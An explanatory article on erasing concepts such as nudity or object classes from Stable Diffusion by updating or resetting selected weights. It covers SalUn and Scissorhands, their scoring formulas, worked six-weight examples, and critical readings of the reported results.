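# Erasing concepts from diffusion models by changing only selected weights

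## How a diffusion model is made to forget, and why the choice of weights might matter

Concept erasure aims to stop a trained image generator from drawing a chosen subject on request, while leaving it able to draw everything else. The subject may be an object, an artist's style, a real person or a whole category such as nudity. Developers want this because they train image generators on huge collections of pictures from the web. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who developed the open text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, warn in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* that its training data contain adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safeguards.

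Some erasure methods change only some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They score every weight by its relevance to the unwanted concept, then update, reset or delete those with the highest scores. Whether this works better than changing all the weights depends on how a diffusion model stores what it has learned.

### How the generator works

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x₀, pick a random step t between 1 and 1,000, draw random noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

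xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ follows a fixed schedule from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so early steps barely touch the image and late steps bury it. A neural network receives xₜ and t and outputs a guess at the noise, ε̂. The loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise. In a text-to-image model the network also receives a prompt c, and the loss becomes

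L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and subtracts part of the predicted noise at each step, adding a little fresh noise at every step except the last. The same network handles every step and every subject, and nothing in this procedure assigns a subject to a particular part of the network.

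*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) reduced the computation enough to make large images practical by running the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which compute a query from each position in the latent and a key and a value from each piece of the prompt. Each position then receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well its query matches the corresponding keys.

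Stable Diffusion 1.4, the usual test model for erasure, follows this design and has three parts. An autoencoder shrinks a 512 × 512 image to a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each point, and turns the finished latent back into a picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. It comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and stays frozen while the rest trains. A U-Net, a network that narrows its input and then widens it again, predicts the noise. CompVis, which published the model, reports 123 million weights in the text encoder and 860 million in the U-Net. Stability AI gave Stable Diffusion 2 a different text encoder but kept a U-Net of about the same size, and later systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Results on version 1.4 may not carry over to these newer models.

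One more ingredient, guidance, affects how thorough an erasure has to be. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blank out the prompt for a random share of training examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. (For Stable Diffusion 1.4 the share was 10%.) The sampler then combines the two predictions, with ∅ standing for the empty prompt:

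guided prediction = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + s · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

At s = 0 the model ignores the prompt, and at s = 1 it follows the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, the sampler also pushes away from the unprompted prediction, which makes individual images better but the whole set less varied. Papers define the weight differently. Ho and Salimans use w = s − 1. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, give the weight a range of 0 to 1 but sample Stable Diffusion at 7.5, so the stated range appears to be a mistake. At 7.5 the sampler multiplies any remaining difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions, so a model that still responds faintly to a prompt for the erased concept could still generate it.

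### What counts as forgetting

The terms "forget set" and "retain set" come from machine unlearning, a field that grew out of data protection law and the problem of removing a person's data from a model already trained on it. The forget set is the images or prompts that represent the concept to be erased, and the retain set is those whose generation should stay the same. For an image classifier, both are parts of the training data. The forget set might be all the airplane photographs, and the retain set all the others.

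Researchers often use the text-to-image model itself to generate examples of the concept they want to erase. To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate 800 images from the prompt "a photo of a nude person" as the forget set and 800 from "a photo of a person wearing clothes" as the retain set. The forget set only approximates the concept, and the method does not directly train the model to forget anything the set leaves out.

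The usual standard of comparison is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the forget set. Fan and colleagues trained a small diffusion model this way, leaving out the airplanes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. When prompted for an airplane, the model generated an unrelated image, and its images of the other classes kept their quality. By this standard, a model that has forgotten a class well should generate unrelated images for it, rather than static or a blank square.

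Retraining the model for every request would take too much computing. CompVis estimates that training Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 hours on A100 processors, or about 24 days on the 256 processors its developers used. Fan and colleagues did not retrain Stable Diffusion for comparison, even when they erased only single classes of everyday objects, because of the computing required. Comparison with a retrained model, which defines success in theory, is therefore available for classifiers and small diffusion models but not for Stable Diffusion, the subject of most erasure papers.

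An alternative that takes less compute is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on the existing model, but it can either fail to remove the concept or damage what the model should keep. Fan and colleagues tried several simple versions on the airplane class of their small diffusion model. After extra training on the retain set alone, which was meant to make airplanes fade, the model still drew them. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set, damaged the other classes. So did random labelling, which trains the model to answer the forgotten class with something outside that class.

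In their tests, a classifier fine-tuned on the retain set still recognised 68% of the images in the forgotten class. After gradient ascent it recognised 0.1% of them, but its accuracy on the retained images was 39%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. This is probably because most weights serve many classes at once, so a step that makes the classifier forget airplanes also changes weights it uses to recognise birds.

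### From pruning to masks

Masked methods try to protect other content by leaving most of the shared weights unchanged. They assume that a concept depends mostly on an identifiable part of the weights. If it does, a method can freeze the rest and still erase the concept almost as well. If the concept is instead spread evenly through the network, a random choice of weights should work about as well as a careful one. It is also possible that the weights that matter for airplanes are easy to find but matter just as much for birds.

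Scoring weights is a much older practice than diffusion models. It comes from pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller and faster, and which works because networks usually have far more weights than their task requires. Since 1989, researchers have proposed scores for finding the expendable weights, some based on a weight's size and others on the curvature of the loss around it. *SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) scores each connection by how much deleting it would change the loss. Calculating this exactly takes a separate pass over the data for every weight, usually millions of passes, so *SNIP* uses derivatives to estimate all the changes at once. The resulting score, called connection sensitivity, amounts to the gradient multiplied by the weight's value.

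A single batch of around a hundred images was enough to compute the score. More important for unlearning, the score depends on which images are used. Lee and colleagues argue that the data and the loss together define the task, so the score picks out the connections that matter for that task. When computed on a forget set, it ranks weights by how much they matter to the unwanted concept. Unlearning then changes the high-scoring weights, whereas pruning keeps them and discards the rest.

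Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, combined pruning with machine unlearning. They pruned a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 by deleting the 95% of its weights that were smallest in magnitude, then fine-tuned it on the retain set to make it forget a class. Pruning first raised the fine-tuned classifier's error rate on the forgotten images from 22.5% to 73.6%, compared with 100% for the retrained model. Accuracy on the retained images was 99.9% with or without pruning. Fine-tuning took two and a half minutes, while retraining took 43.

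They also offer a theoretical reason. For gradient ascent on a single training example, they derive an upper bound on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, and this bound shrinks as more weights are pruned. In practice, pruning the network before gradient ascent raised the error rate on forgotten images from 93% to 98%, but lowered accuracy on retained images from 92.6% to 87.7%. That drop is still far smaller than the collapse Fan and colleagues saw with the same method on the same dataset, which suggests that gradient ascent depends heavily on its settings.

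Jia and colleagues' evidence for sparsity only indirectly supports choosing weights by their relevance to a concept. They showed that unlearning is easier in a network with fewer free weights, but not that a class is stored in particular weights. They wanted a pruning method that depended as little as possible on the forget set, and iterative pruning, the variant most closely tied to the training data, brought no benefit in their tests. Later masks for diffusion models, by contrast, select weights using the forget set.

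Fan and colleagues had practical objections too. A good pattern of deletions is hard to find for a diffusion model, and users may not want a generator with most of its weights missing. When they tried a version of Jia and colleagues' method that penalises large weights during unlearning, the diffusion model went on drawing airplanes. So they kept all the weights and used the selection only to decide which ones could move. The general form of such an update is

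new weights = old weights − learning rate × (mask ⊙ gradient)

The mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A weight whose mask entry is zero keeps its old value, and a mask of all ones gives ordinary fine-tuning. The gradient comes from the method's unlearning loss, which often has one term that breaks the link between the prompt and the concept and another that preserves the model's behavior on the retain set. Methods like SalUn fix the mask before the first step. They score every weight on the forget set (SalUn uses the absolute value of the gradient) and set its mask entry to one if the score passes a threshold.

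For masks, sparsity means the share of weights that stay frozen, whereas in pruning it means the share deleted. Fan and colleagues use 50% by default. On the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, that would leave about 430 million weights free to change, so the "selected" weights can make up a very large part of the model.

A score can also be used to choose which weights to reset or delete. Scissorhands (2024) resets the most sensitive weights to fresh values and then trains the whole model to repair the damage, so its later changes can fall anywhere. ConceptPrune, from the same year, sets selected weights to zero and does no fine-tuning. The result depends more on the score being right when less training follows. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a weight, and deletion is usually a large one. A masked update can leave a wrongly selected weight near its old value if changing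 it would not reduce the loss, but deletion without fine-tuning removes it permanently.

### How researchers measure erasure

Unlearning accuracy measures how much a model has forgotten. For a classifier, it is the share of the forget set that the model now gets wrong. For a generator, researchers produce images from the forgotten prompt and count the share that a separate classifier does not recognise as the concept. Jia and colleagues stress that the target is the score of a model retrained without the forget set, which need not be high. When they removed a random tenth of the training images, the retrained classifier still got about 95% of the removed images right because it had learned the same classes from the rest, so the target was 5.4%. For a whole class or concept, the target is close to 100%.

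A perfect score can be misleading, because an image of pure noise also counts as "not an airplane". Fan and colleagues suspected a similar problem in Erased Stable Diffusion, an earlier method that scored 100% on CIFAR-10 but produced clearly worse images of the other classes than the retrained model did.

That second judgement rests on FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the calculation summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those lists:

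FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. In the CIFAR-10 test, the retrained model scored 11.7 and Erased Stable Diffusion scored 17.4. FID depends heavily on the reference images, so figures from different papers are seldom comparable. For example, Ho and colleagues' original diffusion model scored 3.17 against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. Because FID pools many images, it can also miss the loss of a single neighbouring concept.

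The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, which FID does not. CLIP converts the image and the prompt into vectors, and the score measures how closely they point in the same direction. Higher is better. The test is not entirely independent of Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose own text encoder comes from CLIP.

To test whether a model has forgotten nudity, most researchers run the I2P (inappropriate image prompts) set through the erased model and count the exposed body parts that NudeNet, a detector, labels in the resulting images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced this set of 4,703 real prompts, which were collected from a search site for generated images and cover seven categories of inappropriate content. Many of the prompts sound harmless, and even those with low toxicity scores can be likely to produce inappropriate images.

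NudeNet has false positives, so a few detections after erasure do not necessarily mean that the model still generates nudity, and someone has to check the flagged images. The count can also fall because the model has stopped drawing people properly. The prompts do not guarantee an inappropriate image, so a count means little unless it is compared with the unmodified model's count on the same prompts.

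## SalUn: updating only the weights with the largest gradients

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, fine-tunes half of a model's weights and uses a mask to freeze the rest. Fan and colleagues released the paper in October 2023, and the machine learning conference ICLR accepted it as a spotlight. They took the idea from saliency maps, which use gradients to show how strongly each pixel affects a classifier's output. SalUn computes the same kind of gradient for weights instead of pixels.

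The mask only determines which weights can change, so it works with any unlearning method that trains by gradient steps. Fan and colleagues tried it with four methods on classifiers and built SalUn on random labelling, because that combination came closest to retraining. The choice was risky for diffusion models, since random labelling without a mask had damaged the classes they wanted their small model to keep.

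### One gradient, computed before training

The mask comes from a forget loss, ℓ_f. For an image generator this is the ordinary noise-prediction error, averaged over the forget set. Fan and colleagues compute its gradient once, at the original weights θₒ, and drop the signs. A weight gets a mask entry of one if its score reaches a threshold γ:

mask = 1 where |∇ℓ_f(θₒ)| ≥ γ, and 0 elsewhere

Without the sign, a high score means only that a small change to the weight would raise or lower the model's error on the forget set. The score doesn't take the retain set into account, so a weight that matters to every picture, such as one that helps draw sharp edges, can score as highly as one that matters only to airplanes.

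Fan and colleagues set γ to "the median of the gradient vector". They must mean the median of the absolute values. Gradients have both signs, so their plain median is usually close to zero, and almost every weight would pass that threshold. The vector covers all the weights, so γ is a single global threshold. It can select nearly all the weights in one layer and hardly any in another, whereas a separate median for each layer would select half the weights in every layer.

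A global threshold also compares raw gradients from layers that work on different scales. A cross-attention layer multiplies queries by keys, so doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights would leave its output unchanged. But this would halve the gradients of the query weights and double those of the key weights. SalUn could then select different weights in two models that generate identical images. Connection sensitivity, the pruning score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, would be the same in both models.

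Two programs that both compute "gradient saliency" can also produce different masks from the same images if one takes absolute values before combining gradients and the other takes them after. SalUn's formula averages the gradient over the forget set and then takes the absolute value, so opposite gradients from different images cancel. *Source code for vision_unlearning.utils.parameter_attribution*, from a separate software library called Vision Unlearning, adds noise to a batch of images at random steps, computes the gradient, and adds its absolute values to a running total after each batch. A weight with a gradient of 0.6 on one batch and −0.6 on the next would score zero by SalUn's formula and 1.2 in Vision Unlearning. The running total is closer to diagonal Fisher information, which also prevents cancelling because it averages squared gradients.

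### An example with six weights

Suppose a network has only six weights. The forget gradients in the table below have absolute values of 0.10, 0.80, 0.30, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. Their median is 0.25, halfway between 0.20 and 0.30, so only weights 2, 3 and 6 have gradients above it. The next step multiplies the gradient of the training loss by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from those three weights.

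| Weight | Old value | Forget gradient | Mask | Training gradient | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.80 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.20 |
| 5 | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

Weight 1 stays at 0.90 although it has the second-largest training gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning would have moved it to 0.86. Training computes a new gradient at every step, but the mask never changes, so weight 1 remains frozen even if changing it would help erase the concept.

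A weight's size does not affect its SalUn score. Weight 6 is selected even though it is almost zero, while weight 4, the largest, has the lowest score. Connection sensitivity instead uses the absolute value of each forget gradient multiplied by its weight. This gives 0.09, 0.04, 0.12, 0.06, 0.14 and 0.012, so the top half would be weights 1, 3 and 5. Only weight 3 appears in both selections. Weights 2 and 6 drop out because deleting a weight that is already close to zero changes little.

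SalUn trains its diffusion models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, so the actual updates differ from the simple subtraction in the table. The mask still determines which weights change.

### What the training minimises

For an image generator, SalUn minimises this loss:

L = average of ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c′) − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + α · (noise-prediction loss on the retain set)

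The term before the plus sign erases the concept. Training adds noise to an image of the unwanted concept to get xₜ, then gives the network this noisy image twice, once with the concept's own prompt, c, and once with a different prompt, c′. The term is the squared difference between the two predictions, so it falls as the model learns to treat both prompts alike. The true noise ε does not appear in it, so the model can reduce this term and still remove noise well.

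Both predictions come from the model being trained, so the difference can also shrink because the prediction for c′ drifts towards the unwanted concept. An implementation can avoid this by treating the prediction for c′ as a fixed target. The second term of the loss, which is the usual training loss on the retain set weighted by α, also counteracts the drift.

To erase nudity, Fan and colleagues computed the mask with "a photo of a nude person", the prompt they had used to generate their nude images. They then trained the model to respond to that prompt as it does to "a photo of a person wearing clothes", the prompt used to generate their clothed images. Training ran for five epochs with eight images per batch, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and an α of 0.5. If an epoch is one pass through the 800 images of the forget set, training took only 500 steps.

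The substitute prompt also affects sampling. If the erasure works, guidance for the nude prompt pushes the picture strongly towards a clothed person. Gradient ascent has no such target, which probably helps explain why random labelling can produce coherent pictures where gradient ascent produces damaged ones.

So the mask and the training use different losses. The mask selects weights that affect how well the model removes noise from nude images, while the training depends on weights that affect the difference between two prompts. The two groups may overlap a great deal, but the method doesn't ensure it. For example, a weight that affects skin texture might score high but do little to distinguish the prompts, while a cross-attention weight that does distinguish them might fall below the median.

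Every image in the retain set shows a person wearing clothes, so the training loss does nothing directly to preserve landscapes, animals or buildings. Their only protection comes from the short training run, the low learning rate and whatever the roughly 430 million frozen weights contribute.

SalUn does not change the network's size or structure, and the finished model needs no mask to generate images. In *SalUn Stable Diffusion v1.4 checkpoints*, a-F1 offers converted copies of models with nudity, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes or tench (a fish) erased. Each file contains only the U-Net, and users add the original text encoder and autoencoder themselves. The text encoder therefore turns the word "nude" into the same vectors as before, and the erasure depends entirely on how the U-Net processes them.

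### Results on diffusion models

Fan and colleagues tested object erasure on the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet photos. They prompted Stable Diffusion with "an image of" and the class name, and computed FID on the classes the model was supposed to keep. SalUn averaged 99.82% unlearning accuracy with an FID of 1.22, and Erased Stable Diffusion averaged 99.40% with an FID of 1.49. Forget-Me-Not, another erasure method from 2023, had a similar FID of 1.30 but averaged only 42.54% unlearning accuracy, with 15.4% for golf balls.

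SalUn's lead over Erased Stable Diffusion is smaller than the averages suggest. Erased Stable Diffusion had the better (lower) FID on four of the ten classes, and about two thirds of SalUn's total advantage in FID comes from garbage trucks, where SalUn scored 0.91 and Erased Stable Diffusion scored 2.71.

The comparison also changed between versions of the paper. In the conference version, SalUn and Erased Stable Diffusion are almost level on erasure, and SalUn is slightly ahead on image quality. In another version, SalUn erases far more (99.40% unlearning accuracy against 87.44%) but has slightly worse image quality (an FID of 2.49 against 2.26). For churches alone, the unlearning accuracy of Erased Stable Diffusion is 45.8% in one version and 98.6% in the other. Because the baseline's results vary this much, the conference version's 0.27 difference in FID is hard to interpret.

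The CIFAR-10 diffusion model was small enough for Fan and colleagues to compare SalUn with retraining. SalUn took 1,000 training steps, while retraining took 80,000. SalUn's FID was 11.21, close to the retrained model's 11.69. Fan and colleagues list SalUn's unlearning accuracy as 100% in the results table, but describe it in the accompanying text as 0.84 points below that of Erased Stable Diffusion. The result is good evidence that a short masked run can remove a class from a small model without visible harm to the other nine, although the slightly lower FID does not make SalUn better than retraining.

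In the nudity test, which used the I2P prompts, SalUn had the fewest NudeNet detections for every body part. Erased Stable Diffusion came second, and SalUn's lead over it was especially large for male and female breasts. The paper shows the counts in a chart but doesn't give exact figures in the text. Many of the prompts look nothing like the one used for training, including one for an oil portrait of a woman whose stomach hurts after drinking and another for a person with "epic bionic implants". SalUn was trained only on photographs, so its low counts suggest that the erasure carried over to other styles.

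Fan and colleagues did not report an FID or CLIP score for the model after erasing nudity, and they showed images for only ten prompts, too few to tell whether it still draws people well. Later benchmarks test SalUn on far more kinds of content.

### How many weights to free

Fan and colleagues chose the default of 50% sparsity by trying other values. They erased airplanes from the small diffusion model using masks that froze between 10% and 90% of the weights. At 10% sparsity, the model stopped generating airplanes but generated the other classes less well (over-forgetting), and at 90% it still generated airplanes (under-forgetting). The middle of the range avoided both problems.

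The failure at 90%, where only a tenth of the weights were updated, casts some doubt on the idea that a concept depends on a small set of weights. If the gradient had found such a set, updating a tenth of the network should have been enough. The airplane class may be spread across more weights, the gradient may rank the weights badly, or 1,000 steps may be too few when only a tenth of the weights can change. The test cannot separate these explanations, because updating fewer weights also reduces the total change to the model when the other settings stay the same. A lower learning rate or a shorter run might produce much the same trade-off without any mask.

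The best sparsity also depends on the task. When Fan and colleagues removed random training images from a classifier, the best sparsity rose with the number of images. They reason that a larger forget set affects the model more, so more weights need to stay frozen. They searched for the best sparsity between 10% and 90% in the classifier experiments, but used 50% in the diffusion experiments unless they stated otherwise. In their conference talk, they list "fine-grained masking methods" among the work's limitations.

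SalUn also includes a version with no fixed mask. This version lets every weight change but adds a penalty to the loss, equal to β times the total absolute distance of the weights from their original values. After each step, the algorithm moves every weight back towards its original value by a fixed amount, the step size times β. Any weight that is already within that amount of its original value is reset to it.

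In the six-weight example, a β of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1 give a pull of 0.03. Without a mask, the first step moves the weights by −0.04, −0.02, 0.05, −0.01, −0.03 and 0.02. After the pull, only weights 1 and 3 have changed, to 0.89 and 0.42. Weight 1 can now move because the selection depends on the training loss itself, which removes the mismatch between the two losses. The selection can also change at later steps, because a weight that returned to its original value may move further next time. However, β has to be tuned. Fan and colleagues had the best results when β started high and declined steadily.

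The SalUn paper calls this soft thresholding. It reports that the method does not outperform the fixed mask, and suggests that a strictly sparse mask helps. On the paper's main classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, soft thresholding had an average gap to retraining of 2.19 points when a tenth of the training images were removed (the forget set), compared with 1.15 for SalUn. But on VGG-16, an older type of classifier, soft thresholding came closer to retraining at all five sizes of forget set, for example with a gap of 0.94 against 1.29 at 10%. Choosing the weights in advance may therefore be better only for some networks.

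### Evidence for the mask itself

SalUn combines the mask with random labelling, a retain set and a tuned learning rate, so its good results do not show that the mask caused them. The most detailed evidence on the mask comes from classifiers, where Fan and colleagues ran four unlearning methods with and without it. They used each method to make a classifier forget a random tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, then compared the result on four measures with a model retrained without those images. One measure is the share of forgotten images classified as unseen by a membership inference attack, which guesses whether an image was used in training. The average gap is the mean distance from the retrained model over the four measures, in percentage points.

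| Method | Error on forgotten images | Accuracy on retained images | Accuracy on test images | Membership inference | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.24 | 100.00 | 94.26 | 12.88 | 0 |
| Random labelling | 7.61 | 99.67 | 92.83 | 37.36 | 7.15 |
| Random labelling with mask | 2.85 | 99.62 | 93.93 | 14.39 | 1.15 |
| Fine-tuning on retain set | 0.63 | 99.88 | 94.06 | 2.70 | 3.78 |
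| Fine-tuning with mask | 5.33 | 96.06 | 89.89 | 11.82 | 2.37 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.69 | 99.50 | 94.01 | 1.70 | 4.12 |
| Gradient ascent with mask | 0.84 | 99.44 | 94.24 | 1.62 | 4.06 |
| Influence unlearning | 1.07 | 99.20 | 93.20 | 2.67 | 4.06 |
| Influence unlearning with mask | 5.38 | 94.92 | 88.67 | 9.40 | 3.57 |

Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the forgotten images had never been in the training data, and changes them accordingly. The mask narrowed the average gap for all four methods, but only negligibly for gradient ascent.

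The mask's improvement to random labelling looks large, but about 96% of it comes from membership inference. Without a mask, the attack classified 37% of the forgotten images as unseen, compared with 13% for a retrained model, because the wrong labels had made those images stand out. With the mask, the figure fell to 14%. The average gap from the retrained model on the other three measures fell only from 1.38 points to 1.03. The membership inference result is a real gain for privacy, where an attacker should not be able to tell which images someone asked to remove. It has little bearing on whether an image generator still draws airplanes, or draws birds as well as before.

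The results for plain fine-tuning conflict more directly with the case for masks. The mask brought the forgetting measures closer to retraining, but accuracy fell from 99.88% to 96.06% on the retained images and by about four points on test images. Influence unlearning shows the same pattern. This is odd because fine-tuning trains the classifier on the retained images, and freezing half of the weights should not by itself make it worse on them. A different learning rate is a plausible cause. Fan and colleagues searched for the best learning rate between 0.001 and 0.1 for fine-tuning and random labelling, but between 0.0005 and 0.05 for SalUn, for which they also searched over sparsity. Some of the difference between the masked and unmasked results may therefore come from the tuning.

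SalUn's loss of accuracy on the retained images is clearer with larger forget sets. When half of the training images were removed, SalUn had an average gap of 2.65, against 6.65 for random labelling, but its accuracy on the retained images was 94.28%, against 99.55%. With Swin-T, a transformer classifier, and a tenth of the images removed, SalUn again had the smaller average gap, 4.07 against 4.99, but its accuracy on the retained images was 86.27%, against 98.23% for random labelling. The average gap gives a loss of retained accuracy no more weight than an equal error in membership inference, so a method can reduce its average gap while becoming less accurate on the retained images.

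The mask did better at removing a whole class, which is closer to erasing a concept. Random labelling alone made the ResNet-18 misclassify 89.33% of the forgotten class, and SalUn raised this to 99.91%. Accuracy on the retained images was 99.92% without the mask and 99.93% with it, so there was almost no damage to other classes for the mask to prevent. A version of Jia and colleagues' sparse method, which penalises large weights, had the same average gap as SalUn, 0.56 points.

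Removing a tenth of the images took 2.66 minutes with SalUn and 2.64 minutes with random labelling, so the mask added almost no time. It saved none either, even though half of the weights stayed frozen.

These classifier tests don't show that it matters which half of the weights the mask selects. Fan and colleagues tested this on the small diffusion model by comparing SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size. They erased airplanes and published four images for the airplane prompt and one for each of the other nine classes. The random mask produced noisy images for the airplane prompt and reduced the quality of four of the other classes. The airplane prompt gave cleaner images with SalUn's mask, and the other classes looked better.

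The pictures support the claim that selection matters, but they cover one class and one small model, with no unlearning accuracy or FID for the random masks. Thirteen images per method cannot show how much the outcome varies from one random mask to another. The model with the random mask stopped drawing airplanes but forgot too much, much as random labelling had done with no mask. Updating an arbitrary half of the weights was therefore apparently enough to remove the class, and any advantage of selecting weights by gradient lay in doing less damage. A controlled comparison from 2026 tests that advantage.

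## Scissorhands: resetting the most sensitive weights, then repairing the whole model

*Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) scores the weights on the forget set, overwrites the highest-scoring ones with random values, and then trains the whole network to recover its other abilities without recovering the concept. SalUn, by contrast, trains only the weights its score selects. Wu and Harandi developed their method at Monash University at about the same time as SalUn. They credit Jia and colleagues' work on sparsity for the idea of removing something from the network first and relearning afterwards.

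### Estimating the effect of a deletion

The score is *SNIP*'s connection sensitivity, computed on the forget set. Write ℓ(θ) for the loss of the intact model, averaged over that set. The exact score of weight j is then

sⱼ = ℓ(θ) − ℓ(θ with θⱼ set to 0)

For the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the exact calculation would take about 860 million passes over the data.

Lee and colleagues derive their shortcut by attaching a multiplier mⱼ to each weight, so that the network computes with mⱼθⱼ instead of θⱼ. At mⱼ = 1 the weight works as usual, and at mⱼ = 0 it is gone. If the multiplier can also take values in between, the loss has a slope with respect to it, and the chain rule gives that slope at mⱼ = 1:

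∂ℓ/∂mⱼ = (∂ℓ/∂θⱼ) · θⱼ

Deleting the weight moves its multiplier by one full unit, from 1 to 0. If the slope stayed the same all the way, the loss would fall by exactly the amount of the slope. So

sⱼ ≈ θⱼ · ∂ℓ/∂θⱼ

which is the weight's value times its gradient. A small sample of the data can be enough. In one CIFAR-100 experiment, Wu and Harandi computed the scores from about 3% of the forget set.

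The estimate can be badly wrong because it assumes a constant slope. Take a network with one weight, w = 2.1, and a loss of (w − 2)². The gradient is 0.2, so the estimated score is 2.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, which predicts that deleting the weight would lower the loss by 0.42. Deleting it would actually raise the loss from 0.01 to 4, so the exact score is −3.99. The estimate has the wrong sign and is far too small in magnitude, because the slope is slight near the minimum at w = 2 but becomes much steeper as the weight moves to 0. Scores based on curvature would account for this change in slope, but Lee and colleagues point out that the full matrix of curvatures is intractable for a large network.

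*SNIP* avoids the worst of this problem because it prunes a network before training, when the weights are still random and the gradients are large. Scissorhands applies the same formula to a finished model. The classifiers in Wu and Harandi's tests recognised 100% of the forget set before unlearning, so their gradients on those images were probably very small. The score may still rank the weights usefully, but it is a poor estimate of the damage from deleting each one.

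### Why the sign matters

Wu and Harandi define the score so that a positive value means the loss is higher with the weight than without it. Deleting such a weight should therefore make the model better at the unwanted concept, while the weights that the concept depends on have negative scores. Yet the paper selects the weights with the highest sⱼ, and neither its formula nor its pseudocode takes an absolute value. Taken literally, the method would reset the weights that hinder the concept rather than those that support it most.

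Lee and colleagues rank by magnitude instead. They reason that a connection with a large derivative of either sign has a considerable effect on the loss, so the pruned network should keep it in order to learn. Wu and Harandi say they adopt this earlier criterion, so they may well have used magnitudes in their experiments and left the step out of the paper. Anyone who implements the method from the printed formula could easily select different weights.

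In the six-weight example from the SalUn section, ranking by magnitude and ranking by the printed formula give the same result because all six products are positive. If Scissorhands reset half of the weights, it would overwrite weights 5, 3 and 1 either way. If the forget gradient of weight 5 were 0.20 instead of −0.20, its product would be −0.14, so deleting it should raise the forget loss more than deleting any other weight. Weight 5 would still rank first by magnitude but last by the printed formula, in which case Scissorhands would reset weight 4 instead.

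In unlearning, ranking by magnitude has the drawback of selecting weights that hinder the concept along with weights that support it. If the estimates were accurate, it would be best to select the weights with the most negative scores. But the estimates can have the wrong sign, as the one-weight example shows, so ranking by magnitude is probably safer.

### The reset

Wu and Harandi describe the reset as reinitialising "the top-k percent" of the weights. But in the experiments they set k between 0.9 and 1 and report that accuracy rises with k because the method resets fewer weights. Both statements make sense only if k is the share of weights that the reset leaves unchanged, so the method resets at most a tenth of the weights.

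A separate implementation fits this reading. RamailoTech's open-source package *Unlearn Diff*, available on PyPI, includes Scissorhands, SalUn and seven other erasure methods. Its default mask sparsity for Scissorhands is 0.90. If the mask covered the whole U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the reset would overwrite about 86 million weights, a fifth as many as SalUn's default mask allows to change.

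Wu and Harandi compared several kinds of new values for the reset weights by making a CIFAR-10 classifier forget a random tenth of its training images. They measured the average gap to retraining as Fan and colleagues did.

| New value of the reset weights | Accuracy on forgotten images | Accuracy on retained images | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model, for comparison | 94.81 | 100.00 | 0 |
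| Random, uniform distribution | 95.40 | 98.93 | 1.62 |
| Random, Gaussian distribution | 94.68 | 97.94 | 1.80 |
| Zero | 96.10 | 99.09 | 1.96 |
| One | 84.28 | 87.18 | 10.46 |

Results varied more between repeated runs of the same version than between the uniform, Gaussian and zero versions, so setting the weights to zero worked about as well as giving them random values. Setting them to one did lasting damage. A simple explanation is that one is so large for a weight in such a network that ten epochs of repair could not undo the harm. Wu and Harandi instead suggest that it prevents the repair from finding a valid training step, but their equations always have a valid step.

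The reset also harms what the model should keep, because the score doesn't depend on the retain set. When Wu and Harandi computed the score from a larger share of the forget set, accuracy fell on the forgotten images, the retained images and new test images. They think this happens mainly when the forgotten and retained images come from the same distribution, as they do when the forget set is a random sample. The two sets differ more for a concept such as nudity, but pictures of nude and clothed people still have much in common.

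### The repair

Training on the retain set alone would restore much of the lost quality. Wu and Harandi worry that it would also bring back the forgotten material, because a model that relearns how to draw clothed people relearns most of what it needs to draw nude ones. They therefore minimise a combined loss:

L = (loss on the retain set) − λ · (loss on the forget set)

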